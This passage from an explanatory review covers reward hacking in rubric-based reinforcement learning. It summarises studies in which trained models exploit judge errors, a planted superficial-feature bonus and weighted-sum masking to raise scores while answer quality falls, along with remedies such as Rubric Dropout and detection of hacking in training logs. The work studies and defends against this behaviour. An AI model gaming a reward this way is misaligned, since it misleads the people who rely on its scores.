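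| | Before training | After, same mix | After, indoor tables easier to book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct bookings | 40 | 73 | 30 |
| Indoor bookings with full marks | 15 | 27 | 70 |
| Runs that lose points | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of runs with full marks | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| AUC | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every run gets full marks in both cases, although the agent gets much better in one and worse in the other. A score can therefore stop predicting success even when training on it improves the agent.

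The missing terrace is an error in the criteria, but judges also make errors. If a judge sometimes counts a promise to confirm by e-mail as a confirmation, training will make runs that end with such a promise more common. Raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure is called reward hacking, whether the error is in the criteria or in the judging.

False passes are especially harmful in training because the agent can learn to repeat them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes agents that satisfy a procedural requirement, such as using a tool, without really using the result. Rubric criteria can reduce false passes by making a judge stricter. *WebGym* (2026), which trains web agents on a rubric-based verdict, compared three judges' verdicts with human verdicts on 80 runs. Adding a rubric raised the precision of all three judges, although GPT-4o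 also rejected more of the successful runs.

### Training on a judge's mistakes

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separated the two kinds of error in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), a study of single responses to medical and science questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on model-written rubrics, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models then graded the same responses on the same criteria, so any difference in scores came from the judge.

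Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. The table shows how much of their weight went to criteria that all three panel members considered unmet:

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

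Part of the rise with GPT-4o-mini may occur because, once a model has made the improvements it can, more of its newly credited criteria will be chance grading errors. But quality also fell on HealthBench, whose physician-written criteria were not used in training. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end of training.

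The judges made familiar kinds of mistakes. They accepted part of what a criterion required, treated something implied as stated, or gave credit for a related topic. The proportions of each kind hardly changed during training, so the model seems to have found more mistakes of the same kinds rather than new ones.

Training requires a very large number of verdicts, which makes a better judge difficult to use as a remedy. Sun and colleagues found that, among judges of computer-use agents, those that remained reliable on hard runs cost far too much for training.

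In June, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied judge errors by adding one on purpose. They also worked with single responses. The training score was

training score = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

where the bonus was 1 if the response had a chosen superficial feature of wording, tone or format, and 0 otherwise. Tracking the clean score separately let them see when the two diverged.

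Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature was already about as common in good responses as in bad ones than when it was rarer in good ones. Training without the bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. In the three HealthBench runs where it exploited the bonus, it ended at 36.1, 43.2 and 44.4, so two of the three runs still improved it slightly. The researchers chose the size of the bonus, so these results show what a biased judge can do, but not how often models exploit such a bias in ordinary training.

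### Training on incomplete criteria

A strong judge didn't solve the second problem. On the medical questions, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge to the untrained one. When given the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's responses were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

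The rubrics' weighting may have encouraged this. About 90% of the weight went to things a response should include, and less than 9% to whether its claims were true or it avoided something undesirable. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of accuracy and avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The researchers didn't retrain the model on a more balanced rubric, so these results don't show that the weighting caused the difference.

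*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested another explanation, also on single responses. With a weighted sum, a model can learn to exploit masking, collecting easy points to make up for missing an important criterion. Training Qwen3-4B this way raised its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria agreed by physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, fell by more than half. Here are the scores on those separate criteria with other ways of calculating the reward:

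| Training reward | Score on the physicians' separate criteria |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a limit that made answers 42% shorter | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only for complete groups | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids its credit | 36.8 |

Changing how the points were combined recovered 32% to 38% of the loss, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. But every version stayed far below the untrained model. The untrained model wasn't better in every respect, though, because its cautious answers missed most of the question-specific criteria.

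Scores on tests with answer keys changed much less. After training on medical rubrics with the weighted sum, the model's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2% to 62.6%. After training on science rubrics, its score on the science test GPQA rose from 41.1% to 44.7%. So how much damage training appears to do depends heavily on whether the independent measure covers the whole response or only the final answer.

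### Grading on a random part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposed an inexpensive way to reduce the damage. The researchers again worked with single responses, training Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much, graded the model's answers to separate test questions from HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science.

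With ordinary training, the score Claude gave the largest model on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave it kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two judges' scores widened from 29 to as much as 44 percentage points. Claude's scores aren't ground truth, but a widening gap is better evidence of reward hacking than a constant one, which could just mean that Claude is stricter.

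The remedy is to grade on a new random subset of the rubric at each training step, keeping at least three criteria. The same subset applies to all attempts at a prompt, so their scores remain comparable. Because the subset changes between steps, a trick that satisfies only one criterion raises the score only some of the time.

Meeting a criterion honestly is also rewarded only some of the time, so it isn't obvious why the method should help. Averaged over many subsets, it favors the same responses as the full rubric, but it adds noise, especially for responses whose advantage depends on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues suspect that this noise makes narrow tricks harder to learn, though they present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

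These are the results for the largest model. The late scores and gaps are averages over steps 400 to 600:

| Criteria ignored | HealthBench-Hard, peak | Late score | Late gap | ResearchQA, peak | Late score | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 points | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 points |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.7 points | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.9 points |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 38.4 points | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5 points |

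The method slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, Claude's score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600 when half the criteria were ignored, and 21.5 points with the full rubric. For the smaller models, the late score improved by 0 to 5.3 points. Ignoring 60% of the medical criteria was slightly worse than ignoring none. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences may be luck.

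Overlapping criteria weaken the method. If two criteria test the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being ignored, both are ignored only 25% of the time. Ignoring similar criteria as a group improved the results further. Giving extra weight to the criteria that separated the attempts most clearly made the results worse than ordinary training, with a HealthBench-Hard score of 27.0% late in training.

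Stopping at the right time would have helped far more on ResearchQA, where ordinary training peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the best late score in the table. The training score can't be used to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising, but other signals might work. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it would be to write the same responses without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. Wang and colleagues built an agent that looks for reward hacking in training logs, without access to the clean score. The agent detected reward hacking in all six affected runs and placed the start within the expected range in four.

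Rubric Dropout also can't supply a missing requirement, because if the full list omits the terrace, every part of it does too. *RubricArmor* (2026), described earlier, repairs such gaps before training. Other methods revise the criteria during training. For the research agent *DR Tulu* (2025), these revisions include new rules against exploits that appear along the way, according to the survey by Chen and colleagues. Gandhi and colleagues tell their rubric writer to keep criteria about behavior only if they causally predict success or failure, but the writer has to judge this without access to the outcomes.

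### Agents that became more successful

*CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for training agents on model-written criteria. GPT-5 read existing traces of agents calling software tools and wrote a checklist for each turn of the conversation. Each item cited evidence in the trace, defined a pass, and listed any items that had to come first. A small model then graded new attempts, and the conversation ended early if the agent missed an item needed for the next turn.

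The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 8,000 conversations and tested it on benchmarks with their own scoring. The comparison is with a model that learned only by imitating the same conversations:

| Benchmark | Imitation | Training on checklists |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 18.4% | 26.8% |
| BFCL-V4, conversations with several turns | 26.8% | 36.5% |
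| BFCL-V4, web search | 13.5% | 27.5% |
| ToolSandbox | 55.3 | 68.2 |

These are large gains, and the agent trained with simulated tools, so it hadn't simply practiced on the benchmarks. Giving credit for each step made the checklist score rise faster at first, but training later collapsed. Rewarding the run as a whole was more stable, probably because it averaged out some of the judge's errors.

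Criteria can also supplement an answer key. In *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a model splits a hard search question into facts that the agent must establish and support with sources. The rubric score counts only if the final answer is correct:

reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × rubric score

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and the rubric score is relative to the best attempt at the same question. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good the research looks, while a correct one earns between 0.7 and 1. The table compares this with two other rewards for an agent with 30 billion parameters, tested on questions with known answers:

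| Training reward | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 16.0% | 24.1% | 51.3% | 51.1% |
| Partial credit for wrong answers | 13.1% | 17.1% | 51.7% | 52.8% |
| Rubric credit for correct answers only | 17.9% | 26.0% | 55.3% | 53.7% |

Partial credit for failed runs lowered success on two of the four benchmarks, while rubric credit for successful runs raised it on all four. The two methods also gave credit for different things, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of requiring a correct answer. Still, it suggests that rubric criteria are safer to train on when meeting them can't make up for failing the task.

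Training on a model's verdicts can work better than training on exact checks. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two computer-use agents with different rewards, then tested them on other tasks using the official checks of the benchmark OSWorld. Averaged over both agents, success was 26.5% after training on the official checks, 29.8% after training on SeekJudge's scores, and 24.1% after training with OS-Themis, the judge that picks milestones after seeing the run. SeekJudge rates every run on the same seven scales, so this result isn't evidence for task-specific rubrics. Each area had only 12 to 24 tasks, and the agents trained on official checks did best on the training tasks, so they may have learned habits that didn't carry over.

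Some methods use scores only to choose training examples. Ding reports that training on pairs of better and worse runs chosen with AdaRubric raised task success by 6.8% to 8.5% over the best alternative. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also improved coding agents by selecting runs with a rubric-based judge. Using scores this way is probably less risky than reinforcement learning, because the agent learns from a fixed set of runs and can't keep searching for new mistakes in the judge's scoring.

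### Why the agent results look better

The criteria may be part of the reason. CM2's items are tied to particular actions and evidence, and failing an essential item can end the run. The medical rubrics mostly rewarded including more material, which could make up for a missed decision. A booking agent graded on whether a confirmation exists has fewer ways to gain points without doing the work than a model graded on whether its answer mentions 30 topics.

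But the studies also measured different things. The agent benchmarks mostly check whether the agent completed the task or answered correctly, so they would not detect an agent that became wordy or careless in other ways. The single-response studies tested for that kind of damage. No experiment has trained agents and single-response models on comparable rubrics and judged both in the same way, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

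No published study seems to have measured how an agent rubric's AUC changes during training, either. The closest evidence is that Yao and colleagues' fitted rubrics were less accurate on attempts made during training. But the rubrics also hadn't been fitted to those attempts, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the training itself.
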